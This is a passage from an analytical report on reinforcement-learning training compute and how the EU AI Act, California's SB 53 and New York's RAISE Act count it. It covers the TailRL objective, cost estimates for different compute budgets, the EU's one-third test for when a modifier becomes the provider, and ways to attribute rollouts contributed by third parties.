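If ordinary RL loses rare solutions because it maximises the average reward, a different objective might keep them. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues, 2026) proposes one called TailRL for tasks with rewards between 0 and 1. TailRL maximises the logarithm of the probability that an answer's reward exceeds a threshold, averaged over all possible thresholds. The logarithm gives more weight to rare events, so raising a probability from 1% to 2% counts as much as raising it from 40% to 80%.

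They prove that the resulting update is a weighted sum of the updates that would improve the best of k answers, for every k:

update = Σ (1/k) × (update for the best of k).

In practice, only the advantage calculation changes. At each threshold, the rollouts that exceed it share one unit of credit equally. Suppose four rollouts earn 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1:

| Reward | Reward minus average | TailRL advantage |
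|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.50 | −0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0 | −0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0 | −0.08 |
| 1 | +0.50 | +0.42 |

Ordinary RL leaves the mediocre answers alone, while TailRL makes them slightly less likely and moves the model towards the single best answer.

In maze navigation, TailRL learned from starting models that succeeded only 0.01% of the time, where methods based on average reward failed. In a code-optimisation task, ordinary RL ended up copying the input program, but the best of 1,024 programs from the TailRL model ran 7.7 times as fast. Ramasubramanian and colleagues chose tasks on which rare successes matter, so the advantage may be smaller elsewhere. Still, the results suggest that the narrowing Yue and colleagues observed comes partly from the usual objective and is not a fixed limit of RL.

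Long agentic tasks are harder to train on, because each rollout takes a lot of compute and success depends on many decisions. Composer 2 summarises its own work when a session outgrows its context, and Cursor applies the final reward to every part of the session, including the summaries, so the model becomes less likely to write summaries that lose important information. This trains a skill that answering a single mathematics question doesn't require, which may be one reason RL could add more in agentic work than in the tests Yue and colleagues used.

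### What 10²¹, 10²³ or 10²⁵ FLOP could buy

The figures below for the three budgets assume a model that uses 32 billion parameters per token and trains on every rollout. The costs also assume H100s at 10% utilisation, rented at Denain and Wu's $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour.

| RL compute | Rollouts of 10,000 tokens | Rental cost | Closest published runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ FLOP | 390,000 | $4,000–8,000 | Yue and colleagues' run (up to 2 × 10²⁰); NVIDIA's 1.5-billion-parameter model (about 3 × 10²¹ to 10²²) |
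| 10²³ FLOP | 39 million | $0.4–0.8 million | R1-Zero (about 2–7 × 10²²); Khatri and colleagues' longest run (about 10²² to 10²³) |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 3.9 billion | $40–80 million | Cursor's part of Composer 2 (about 0.7–2.3 × 10²⁵, including continued pretraining) |

The estimates for NVIDIA, DeepSeek, and Khatri and colleagues come from GPU-hours and assumed utilisation, so any of them could be several times too high or too low.

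RL using 10²¹ FLOP could reasonably be expected to raise pass@1 by 10 to 20 points on one kind of checkable problem, if the starting model has had little RL. Much of this gain would probably come from better formatting and reliability. A model that has already had extensive RL may barely improve, as happened with INTELLECT-2. For a small model, distillation is likely to be a better use of compute if a stronger model's answers are available.

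At 10²³ FLOP, a model with 8 billion parameters would probably be close to its ceiling on a fixed set of problems, so most of the money would be better spent on a larger starting model. R1-Zero shows how much a strong model with no post-training can gain. However, the strongest open-weight models have usually already had RL. No comparable public curve exists for a model of that kind, and Thomson Reuters' gains came from a mixture of methods.

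Composer 2 is almost the only evidence available at 10²⁵ FLOP. It scored 61.7% on Terminal-Bench and 73.7% on SWE-bench Multilingual, which tests software repair in several programming languages. Cursor describes this performance as comparable to that of the best systems at the time, but has not published how much of it came from RL. Extrapolating from smaller runs doesn't help much, because researchers have checked their curves only up to about two or three times the compute used to fit them, and going from 10²³ to 10²⁵ FLOP is a hundredfold increase.

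A buyer at this scale could also run out of problems. At 16 rollouts per problem, 3.9 billion rollouts would need about 240 million problems to avoid repeats, compared with the 136,000 that NVIDIA used. Agentic rollouts of 100,000 tokens would reduce this to about 24 million, still a very large number of tasks to build and check.

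## What the compute thresholds in law count

Composer 2 probably took around 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and the EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk. Whether a model this close to the threshold exceeds it depends on which operations the developer has to count. The EU has published detailed instructions for the count. California and New York use a higher threshold, 10²⁶ FLOP, and their laws mention reinforcement learning but leave most other questions about the count open.

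### The EU's cumulative total

Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Article 51(2) presumes that a model has them once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. Under Recital 111, in the Act's explanatory preamble, the total includes compute used for all activities meant to improve the model before deployment, such as pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning.

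RL is not among the examples, and the annex on compute to the European Commission's 2025 guidelines doesn't mention it either, but the annex still covers it. As a general rule, the Commission expects developers to include all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, and in particular any that contributed directly to parameter updates, as the trainer's work in an RL run plainly does.

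Rollouts fit the Commission's rule on synthetic data. A developer that trains on non-public synthetic data must count the compute used to generate all of it, including any data it discards. In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples, trains on the best 10 and counts the compute for all 100. By the same logic, a coordinator must count the compute for groups of rollouts that the trainer discards because every answer got the same score.

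The last column below applies the Commission's categories to RL, which the Commission has not done itself.

| Compute | Counts towards 10²⁵? | In an RL run |
|---|---|---|
| Passes that update the parameters | Yes | The trainer's work |
| Generating non-public synthetic data, including discarded data | Yes | Rollouts, whether or not the trainer uses them |
| Training existing weights that the developer builds on | Yes | All training of the starting model |
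| Generating publicly accessible synthetic data | No | Public reasoning examples used for fine-tuning |
| Training a reward model or value function | No | Training a judge |
| Running a judge | Unclear | Scoring the rollouts |
| Training a parent model used in distillation | No | Training the stronger model that wrote the examples |
| Research that only teaches people something | No | Abandoned runs and trial settings |
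| Evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) | No | Tests of the model between updates |
| Recalculating intermediate results to save memory | No | The trainer's repeated forward pass |

The annex excludes the training of reward models but does not mention the compute used to run them. A judge's scores determine the updates, so the general rule suggests that a developer should count this compute. Counting it makes little difference for Thomson-1.0-Large, whose judges account for about 6% of the published total, well within the 30% error that the Commission allows. It could make a large difference for a small model with a large judge. If a judge with 70 billion active parameters processes every token that a 7-billion-parameter model generates and trains on, the judge uses 2.5 times as much compute as generation and training combined.

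Compute used to generate rejected samples counts toward the threshold because the developer needed those samples to find the good ones. Compute used in a failed synthetic data experiment does not count if the developer discards the results. Similarly, a run that collapses should not count if the developer keeps nothing from it except lessons for the next attempt.

The distillation exclusion may remove most of DeepSeek-R1's post-training compute from the count. If R1-Zero is a parent model because it supplied R1's first reasoning examples, DeepSeek would count only about 46,000 of the 147,000 GPU-hours. This fits poorly with the general rule, since R1-Zero's training clearly contributed to what R1 could do.

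An 8-bit operation counts the same as a 16-bit one. A developer that estimates compute from its chips therefore has to use the chips' peak speed at the precision it trained in. That speed is often twice as high for 8-bit arithmetic as for 16-bit.

To test whether a model is general-purpose, the Commission uses a threshold of 10²³ FLOP and a narrower measure that includes only compute "directly contributing to parameter updates". In the earlier example, a 32-billion-parameter model generates 10 billion tokens and trains on a twelfth of them. The run takes 8.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP, of which the updates take 1.6 × 10²⁰. If generating rollouts contributes only indirectly to the updates, the run counts as a fifth as much compute under this test as under the other EU test.

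### What happens on either side of 10²⁵

A developer that expects a model's training compute to exceed 10²⁵ FLOP must notify the Commission within two weeks and report its estimate to two significant figures. If it expects to stay below the threshold, it must still track the total, even after release, because the Commission treats any further training by the same provider as part of the same model. A series of RL runs could therefore take a model over the threshold months after its launch.

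A provider can contest the presumption that comes with crossing the threshold, but it has to show that the model is not among the most advanced, for instance with benchmark results. Safeguards are not enough, because in the Commission's view a model with safeguards still has the risk they are meant to reduce. The Commission can also designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel.

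The guidelines are the Commission's interpretation, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can give a binding one. However, the Commission bases its enforcement on them and has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026.

The 2026 amendments to the AI Act neither suspend nor defer these providers' obligations for general-purpose models, as Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* explains. The amendments, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, have been in force since 27 July and mainly postpone duties for high-risk AI systems. The Commission can change the 10²⁵ figure itself through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. An internal note from early 2026 listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model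 providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April the Commission had still not committed to an update.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. The total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to "a preceding foundation model", according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025).

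SB 53's definition is clearer than the EU's texts on the main question about RL, which is whether rollouts count. Generating rollouts is part of the computing for RL, so a developer would struggle to justify leaving them out. The definition also includes integer operations, so it covers training in integer arithmetic, which a strict count of floating-point operations would miss. But it has nothing like the Commission's list of inclusions and exclusions, so a developer has to decide for itself whether to count the compute used for synthetic data, judges, training a teacher model or failed runs.

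The law is not entirely clear about how to count the compute used to train an earlier model. A "frontier developer" is someone who has trained a frontier model and has used, or intends to use, enough computing power on it to meet the 10²⁶ definition. Suppose a company downloads a model that took 9.9 × 10²⁵ operations to train and uses another 2 × 10²⁴ on RL. The finished model took 1.01 × 10²⁶ operations, so it is a frontier model. The company used only 2% of the required compute, so on the most natural reading it is not a frontier developer. A court could decide otherwise, because the definition of a developer refers to a total that includes the original training run.

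The Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out that most of SB 53's duties also depend on a developer's revenue. Only a "large" frontier developer, one with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, has to publish a safety framework and summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments.

New York first enacted its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. The governor signed an amended version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended definition in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* matches California's almost word for word, including the references to RL and to a preceding model.

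Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the original version of the law required more than $100 million in compute costs as well as 10²⁶ operations, and that it also covered models distilled from a frontier model. The amendment removed both provisions. The second matters more for open-weight models, because distillation is often the most effective way to improve a small one. The original law could have covered a 32-billion-parameter model trained on a frontier model's answers if the compute for it cost more than $5 million. Under the amended law, a model whose compute cost slightly more than $5 million is far below the threshold.

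New York's law applies only to models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state, and it exempts academic research at the state's accredited colleges and universities. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) concludes that companies are not frontier developers if they only use, license or host other developers' models or build applications on them. That list does not mention companies that further train those models.

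Both states use the figure that triggered federal reporting under Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025.

### Four runs against the thresholds

The table adds the compute used to train each starting model to the compute used in later training, as if one developer had done both. All figures are in FLOP.

| Run | Starting model | Added training | Total | EU, 10²⁵ | California and New York, 10²⁶ |
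|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-2 | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | Under 10²³ | About 3.6 × 10²⁴ | Below, at 36% | Below, at 4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 0.3–1.0 × 10²³ | About 3.1 × 10²⁴ | Below, at 31% | Below, at 3% |
| Thomson-1.0-Large | 3.7 × 10²⁴ (assumed tokens) | 0.5–4.6 × 10²³ | 3.7–4.1 × 10²⁴ | Probably below, at about 40% | Below, at 4% |
| Composer 2 | 2.9–5.8 × 10²⁴ | 0.7–2.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.0–2.9 × 10²⁵ | Probably above | Below, at 10–29% |

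Every total is an estimate. The only FLOP figure directly from a developer is 4.6 × 10²³, the top of Thomson Reuters' range, and the token-based check suggests that even this is several times too high.

For INTELLECT-2, the starting figure assumes pretraining on the 18 trillion tokens that Qwen reported for its Qwen2.5 models. It leaves out the supervised fine-tuning and RL that turned Qwen2.5-32B into QwQ-32B. The total would reach 10²⁵ FLOP only if that work took almost twice as much compute as the pretraining, which is very unlikely.

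The estimate for INTELLECT-2's own training is deliberately high. If both main experiments had run for two full weeks, with a step every 22 minutes and 10,000 tokens per rollout, the trainer would have processed about 75 billion tokens. Including generation, at 4.5 times the compute of training, the total is about 8 × 10²² FLOP.

DeepSeek measured its GPU-hours for R1, but converting them to FLOP requires an assumption about utilisation, here 5–20%. The conclusion hardly depends on that assumption, because the total would have been only about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP even if the chips had run at full 16-bit speed throughout.

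The starting figure for Thomson-1.0-Large is the least certain because it depends on the assumption that Qwen trained Qwen3.5-397B on 36 trillion tokens, the number Qwen reported for the earlier Qwen3 series. Twice as many tokens would give 7.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, still below the EU threshold.

The Commission's formula multiplies 6 by the total number of parameters and the number of tokens, but it applies only to dense models, which use every parameter for every token. Qwen3.5-397B uses 17 billion of its 397 billion parameters for each token. Using the full number in the formula would give 8.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 23 times the correct figure, and would wrongly put the model far over the EU threshold.

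Composer 2 is the only run near either threshold. If Cursor's "about a quarter" refers to GPU-hours and not FLOP, the run's total compute could be as low as 5.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the EU threshold too.

Crossing the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold doesn't by itself determine who owes the duties. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. Who is responsible for compute that outside contributors supply is a separate question.

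### Capable models below the line

In the first three runs, the starting model accounts for nearly all of the compute. Counting RL changes the total by a few per cent, and no change in the legal definition could bring any of these runs near the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. To cross that threshold through RL alone, DeepSeek would have needed about 7 × 10²⁴ more FLOP for R1. At 10% utilisation, that is roughly 20 million GPU-hours, more than 130 times what it used.

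Yet R1 was a strong model. In DeepSeek's tests, it solved 79.8% of the AIME 2024 math problems. DeepSeek-V3, the assistant built on the same pretrained base, solved 39.2%. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B solved 23.3%, although it took 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, four times the EU threshold and about 13 times R1's total. The EU threshold therefore places only Llama, the weakest of the three on this test, in the category for the most capable models.

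The comparison exaggerates how poorly compute ranks models in general, because competition mathematics is one narrow skill and Llama was about five months older than DeepSeek-V3. But it does show that a model far below the threshold can outperform one far above it on a skill that RL targets.

Composer 2 raises the same difficulty for the American laws. Cursor, its developer, says the model performed about as well on programming tasks as the best systems in March 2026, but its total compute was probably between a tenth and a third of 10²⁶. The performance claim is Cursor's own and covers only programming, so it is not evidence that Composer 2 was equally capable at other tasks.

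In the EU, the Commission can use its designation power to cover a model like R1, but the definitions in California and New York have no such alternative to the compute test. California's legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may in future pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation. From 1 January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definition of a frontier model, but any change would require legislation.

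### The dispute over compute as a proxy

Sara Hooker argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and capability changes too quickly for a fixed threshold to predict risk. One of her examples is Falcon 180B, a large 2023 model that much smaller models outperformed within about a year. Better data and training methods produce more capability per operation, and techniques such as distillation and tool use can raise performance with little additional training compute.

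Toby Ord makes a different objection in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). A user can improve a model's performance by using more compute for each answer, and thresholds on training compute don't count this. For example, with more compute per question, the original Qwen3.5-397B nearly matched the further-trained model on four groups of Thomson Reuters' tests. That extra compute, unlike the further training, doesn't add to a model's legal total.

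Heim and Koessler reply that a threshold is only a first filter, to be followed by capability tests. This is a good answer to complaints about harmless models above the threshold, because the result is only a round of testing and some paperwork, and in the EU the provider can contest the classification. The answer is less convincing for dangerous models below the threshold, because nobody has to run capability tests on them.

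Their own figures suggest that such misses were predictable. If improvements after pretraining are equivalent to a five- to twentyfold increase in compute, R1, at 3.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would be comparable to a model with roughly 1.6 to 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP of pretraining, which is entirely above 10²⁵. A threshold that allowed for the whole effect would have to be between 5 × 10²³ and 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would cover R1 but also many ordinary models.

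Later evidence suggests that compute still matters. Khatri and colleagues found that a larger starting model helped more than extra RL, and their curves predicted the gains from further compute well as long as the method stayed the same. After large gains from RL on an existing model, Cursor chose to train a new one with ten times the compute. Compute still seems to be a fair guide when comparing models of the same age trained in similar ways, but it is a poor guide across the different years and methods that a legal threshold has to cover.

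People who agree that the thresholds are out of date may still disagree about whether to raise or lower them. The EU's standard is relative to the most advanced models, whose training compute keeps rising. Bertuzzi reported that tens of models were likely to pass 10²⁵ within months, and many of them will be well behind the most advanced ones. Under the EU's definition, that is a reason to raise the threshold.

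California and New York define catastrophic risk in absolute terms, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon. As training methods improve, a developer needs less compute to reach a given level of ability. If the requirement halves every year, an ability that took 10²⁶ operations in 2023 would take about 1.3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. To keep covering that ability, the states would have to lower their threshold, even though leading developers are using more compute.

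## When a modifier becomes the provider

Moonshot AI supplied part of the compute behind Composer 2, and Cursor supplied the rest. The AI Act doesn't specify when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the result and takes on the legal duties. In its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission proposed a test that compares the modifier's compute with the original developer's.

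### The one-third test

In the Commission's view, a modifier becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. All three are hard to measure, so the guidelines add an "indicative criterion" based on compute:

1. Is the modifier independent of the original provider? If the original provider does the further training, or someone does it on the provider's behalf, the Commission regards the result as the same model and the test does not apply.
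2. Does the modifier know the original model's training compute, or can it estimate it? If so, it becomes the provider when the modification takes more than a third of that amount.
3. If not, does the original model have systemic risk? If it does, the limit is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. For other models, it is a third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²².

The duties then apply if the modifier places the model on the EU market. That can include internal use, if it is essential to a service for customers.

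The law firm Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) stresses that the ratio applies only to downstream companies. Moonshot could double the training of its own Kimi model without legally creating a new model, but another company that did the same training would become a provider.

For an original model without systemic risk, the Commission uses the same narrow measure as in its 10²³ test, which may leave out rollouts.

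The fallback limits are close to the lowest limits the main test could give, because a general-purpose model normally took at least 10²³ FLOP to train and one with systemic risk normally took at least 10²⁵. A modifier therefore rarely benefits from not knowing the original model's training compute. The lower fallback limit is also cheap to reach. At 35% utilisation, 3.3 × 10²² FLOP takes about 27,000 H100-hours, which costs $40,000 to $80,000 at Denain and Wu's prices.

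A Commission spokesperson told The Stack that companies should find it fairly easy to tell whether they pass the 10²³ test (*Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*). The one-third test is harder because a modifier needs another company's compute figure. According to the European Commission's FAQ, providers must record their computing resources in documentation for the authorities, but providers of open-source models without systemic risk may be exempt. A company that downloads such a model may find no compute figure.

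### Thomson-1.0-Large: the answer depends on Qwen's figure

Thomson Reuters calculated that it used 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP to modify Qwen3.5-397B. The result of the test depends on what the company knows about the original:

| Information about Qwen3.5-397B | Limit | Thomson Reuters' compute as a share of the limit | Provider? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute unknown, no systemic risk | 3.3 × 10²² | About 1,400% | Yes |
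| Compute of 3.7 × 10²⁴ (assuming 36 trillion tokens) | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 37% | No |
| Compute unknown, systemic risk | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 14% | No |

Thomson Reuters stays below the main limit if Qwen used more than about 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. With 17 billion active parameters, that corresponds to 13.5 trillion tokens. Qwen reported training both Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 on more tokens than that, so it very likely did the same for Qwen3.5.

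It is less clear whether this reasoning counts as an estimate. Figures for older models can't give the 30% accuracy that the Commission expects, but Thomson Reuters only needs good reason to believe that the true figure is above 1.4 × 10²⁴. The guidelines don't cover this situation. Applying the fallback would be hard to justify, because it would make the company a provider even though it almost certainly used much less than a third of the original compute.

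The company's own figure is also uncertain. The token-based check gave a total between 4.6 × 10²² and 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP, still above the fallback limit. But if only parameter updates count, the low end falls to about 3 to 4 × 10²², so the company might not be a provider even under the fallback limit.

Thomson Reuters says it doesn't fall under the stricter rules because it is below 10²⁵ FLOP. It could still have the ordinary duties of a provider, which have a much lower threshold.

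### Composer 2: well above a third

According to Cursor, its own training took about three times as much compute as training the base model did. Because "about a quarter" is imprecise, the ratio could be anywhere from 2.3 to 4, or roughly 7 to 12 times the limit.

The result holds even if Cursor measured compute in GPU-hours. With the utilisation rates in the earlier example, Cursor used 0.86 times as many FLOP as Moonshot. If all of Cursor's compute also went to RL, and the trainer used only a quarter of the generated tokens, the updates alone would come to about 0.37 times the base, still just above a third.

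Cursor might argue that a programming model isn't general-purpose. The Commission's draft guidelines gave a model trained only on code as an example of one that might fall outside the rules, but the final version omits that example. The argument would be difficult to make for Composer 2 anyway, because Cursor built it from a general model and it probably kept much of that model's wider ability.

Both cases apply the Commission's published criterion to estimates and developers' statements. Neither is a finding by a regulator.

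### The rule that disappeared from the draft

The Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, published an earlier version of the test in April 2025. Its *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025) set the threshold for a modifier to become a provider at about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP of the modifier's own compute, regardless of how much the original developer had used. Thomson Reuters' published total is about 150 times that threshold.

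The draft also had a rule for original models without systemic risk. If the original compute and the modifier's compute added up to more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the modifier knew or should have known the original figure, the modifier took on the duties for models with systemic risk. The AI Office reasoned that nobody would otherwise have assessed those risks, because the original provider had no duty to do so.

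The final text doesn't contain this rule. Its section on modifiers who take on systemic-risk duties covers only cases where the original model already had systemic risk. The law firm Bird & Bird, in *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, points out that the draft discussed systemic risk only in connection with modifications, while the final text covers it more generally. The Commission may therefore have considered the rule unnecessary.

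Taking a model from below 7.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to above 10²⁵ requires adding more than a third of the original training compute, which makes the modifier the provider under the main test. The ordinary presumption of systemic risk should then apply, because the European Commission counts the compute used to train the starting weights toward the new model's total. Cursor would therefore probably have systemic-risk duties for Composer 2, even though Kimi K2.5, the model it started from, was probably below the threshold.

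The gap covers original models trained with between 7.5 × 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP. The RL run in the first section's example, which takes a model from 9.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to just over 10²⁵, falls into this gap because it adds only 4% of the original compute. The draft would have given systemic-risk duties to a modifier who knew the original figure, but under the final criterion the modifier isn't a provider, and the original provider's model is still below 10²⁵. The Commission could argue that the modification significantly changed systemic risk, but the small amount of added compute would not help its case.

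### Three modifiers in a row

A longer chain makes this gap wider. Suppose a released model took 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and three unrelated companies modify it one after another. Each starts from the previous company's version and adds 30% of the compute used for the first model, all of it in parameter updates:

| Company | Compute added | Share of the first model's compute | Share of the version it started from | Cumulative total |
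|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.8 × 10²⁴ | 30% | 30% | 7.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Second | 1.8 × 10²⁴ | 30% | 23% | 9.6 × 10²⁴ |
| Third | 1.8 × 10²⁴ | 30% | 19% | 1.14 × 10²⁵ |

No company passes the one-third limit on its own, whichever version counts as the original. Together they have added training compute equal to 90% of the first model's, and the final model is above the systemic-risk threshold. If one company had done all this training as a single modification, it would have become a provider.

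The guidelines settle only part of this case. All the compute used to produce the final weights counts towards the 10²⁵ threshold. If one of the companies acted on the original provider's behalf, its work would count as part of the original provider's model. Because the criterion is only indicative, the Commission could still treat the third company as a provider if that company's own modification significantly changed the model.

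The guidelines don't specify whether "the original model" means the first release or the version a company downloaded. They also don't explain whether a later company must add earlier modifications to its own, or how to treat a company that modifies the same model repeatedly. Counting earlier modifications would prevent the gap, but it could make a company responsible for a great deal of training that it neither did nor controlled.

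Chains of this kind already exist on a small scale. A joint laboratory of Thomson Reuters and Imperial College London produced Snowdon-1.0-Large, which Chen and colleagues describe as a version of Qwen3.5-397B with changed political values. Thomson-1.0-Large builds on Snowdon-1.0-Large.

### What the modifier has to do

A modifier that becomes a provider takes on four main duties. It must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build products on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The European Commission limits all four duties to the modification. Thomson Reuters, for example, would have to summarise the data it used, but not the data Qwen used. The original provider keeps its duties for its own model.

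A modifier based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. If it releases the modified model under a free and open-source licence and meets the other conditions for the exemption, it doesn't need the documentation or the representative, but it still needs the copyright policy and the data summary. The exemption doesn't apply if the model has systemic risk.

The duties for systemic risk are much broader. The modifier must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The AI Office's draft required a new risk assessment of the whole modified model. The final guidelines leave out that sentence, and a preamble to the Act says in general terms that a modifier's duties should be limited to the modification. A modifier could use that wording to argue for a narrower assessment, but the final guidelines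 apply the limit only to documentation, copyright and data summaries. The risk of a modification would also be hard to assess separately, because the original abilities and the new training may be dangerous only in combination.

Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In late August 2026, the AI Office acted on the ordinary duties by sending formal requests to more than 30 companies that had not published data summaries, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

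### California looks at the amount, not the ratio

California's SB 53 has no one-third test. The most natural reading is that only a modifier's own compute counts towards the law's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. On that reading, Cursor falls well below the threshold, even though it easily exceeds the EU's one-third threshold.

The results could also be reversed. If someone released a model trained with 6 × 10²⁶ operations and another company added 1.2 × 10²⁶, the second company would be a frontier developer in California but would not become a provider under the EU's ratio, because it would have added only 20% of the original compute.

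### Small modifications with large effects

The main objection to the one-third test is that a modification can change a model considerably with little compute. DeepSeek-R1, for example, solved about twice as many AIME 2024 problems as DeepSeek-V3 after post-training that used only a few per cent of the pretraining compute. The test would not apply here because DeepSeek trained both models. If an unrelated company had done the same post-training on DeepSeek's pretrained weights, its compute would have been far below the one-third threshold.

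Modifying a model can also change its safety. On Chen and colleagues' adversarial tests, Qwen3.5-397B scored 95.9 and Snowdon-1.0-Large scored 78.8. Further training raised the score to 93.4 in Thomson-1.0-Large. The compute ledger has no separate entry for the step that caused the drop. A company that stopped after that step would have had a noticeably weaker model on these tests, and a compute ratio would not have reflected this.

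The European Commission expects a modification that uses more than a third of the original model's training compute to change the model significantly, to use a lot of new data and, when the original had systemic risk, to alter that risk in ways the original provider couldn't foresee. These are reasons to regulate large modifications, but they don't show that smaller ones are unimportant. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet the threshold and says it is mainly meant for the future.

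The limit is relative so that it treats large and small models equally. Training on the same amount of data takes more compute for a large model, so a single limit in FLOP would be stricter for large models. For ordinary training, the parameter count cancels out of the ratio of the modifier's compute to the original developer's, so the modifier exceeds the limit if it trained on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer.

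That removes the effect of model size but not of the amount of original training data. Two models in the Commission's examples have 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters and were trained on 18 and 36 trillion tokens, respectively. A modifier could train the first on about 6 trillion tokens before passing the limit and the second on about 12 trillion, although the models are nearly the same size.

Reaching 12 trillion tokens with RL would take 1.2 billion rollouts of 10,000 tokens each, over 200 times as many as DeepSeek used for R1-Zero. A modifier that uses only RL is therefore very unlikely to pass the limit for a model with that much pretraining.

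In principle, the broader standard of "significant change" could cover a small but important modification. The law firm DLA Piper reads the guidelines this way in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), on its blog Technology's Legal Edge. It describes a case-by-case assessment, with a general presumption that a change is significant if it uses more than a third of the original compute. But according to the European Commission's FAQ, companies that modify a model become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", defined as modifications that use more than a third of the original compute. A company that used 5% could reasonably rely on that answer, even if its training had doubled the model's score on a dangerous skill.

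## Attributing rollouts contributed by third parties

The one-third test assumes that a single modifier did the training. In an open RL run, contributors the coordinator has never met may do most of the computing, as they did in INTELLECT-2. A regulator has to decide which operations belong to the run and who is responsible for the resulting model. These are separate decisions, since a rule can count every contributor's operations toward the model's total without making any contributor responsible for the model.

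### Four ways to count the same run

In the earlier example of a model with 32 billion active parameters, contributors generate 10 billion tokens and validators accept 9 billion. The trainer then trains once on either a quarter or a twelfth of the 10 billion. It uses fewer tokens than the validators accept because it discards groups in which every answer earned the same score.

The trainer's own work counts under all four rules below. They differ only in which rollouts they add to it.

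| Rollouts that count | Total if the trainer uses a quarter (FLOP) | Total if the trainer uses a twelfth (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| All generated | 1.12 × 10²¹ | 8.0 × 10²⁰ |
| Only those accepted | 1.06 × 10²¹ | 7.4 × 10²⁰ |
| Only those trained on | 6.4 × 10²⁰ | 2.1 × 10²⁰ |
| None | 4.8 × 10²⁰ | 1.6 × 10²⁰ |

Counting only the trainer's compute is easy to audit, because the coordinator usually controls those machines. But the total then depends on who owns the hardware. If the coordinator generated the same answers on its own cluster, the finished model would be identical, but its counted compute could be up to five times as high.

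A rule that counts only the organiser's machines fails when contributors also do the training. In *Covenant-72B*, participants computed the weight updates for a 72-billion-parameter model trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, which took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP by the standard formula. The rule would leave out nearly all of that compute.

Counting only the rollouts that the trainer used is better justified, since no other rollout changed the weights. However, contributors have to generate the useless groups of rollouts to find the useful ones. The European Commission counts discarded synthetic data for the same reason.

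The remaining options are to count all generated rollouts or only the accepted ones. The Commission's rule supports counting all of them, but the reason for that rule doesn't apply to every rejected rollout. If a contributor secretly used a smaller model, its answers did nothing to help the trainer find good ones, and multiplying their tokens by the larger model's parameters would overstate the compute used. It is therefore more sensible to count only accepted rollouts, including those the trainer later discards.

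The choice between these two rarely matters. When the trainer uses a twelfth of the tokens, validators would have to reject about 29% of all tokens before the two totals differed by more than the 30% error the Commission allows.

For INTELLECT-2, none of the four rules changes the legal result, because the starting model accounts for nearly all of its roughly 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. They matter near a threshold. The first section's example added an RL run of 4 × 10²³ FLOP to a starting model of 9.8 × 10²⁴. If the trainer used a twelfth of the tokens, the four totals are:

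- 1.020 × 10²⁵ with all rollouts;
- 1.017 × 10²⁵ with accepted rollouts;
- 9.91 × 10²⁴ with the rollouts trained on;
- 9.88 × 10²⁴ with the trainer's compute alone.

The first two are above the EU's systemic-risk threshold and the last two are below it.

### Why tokens are easier to count than GPU-hours

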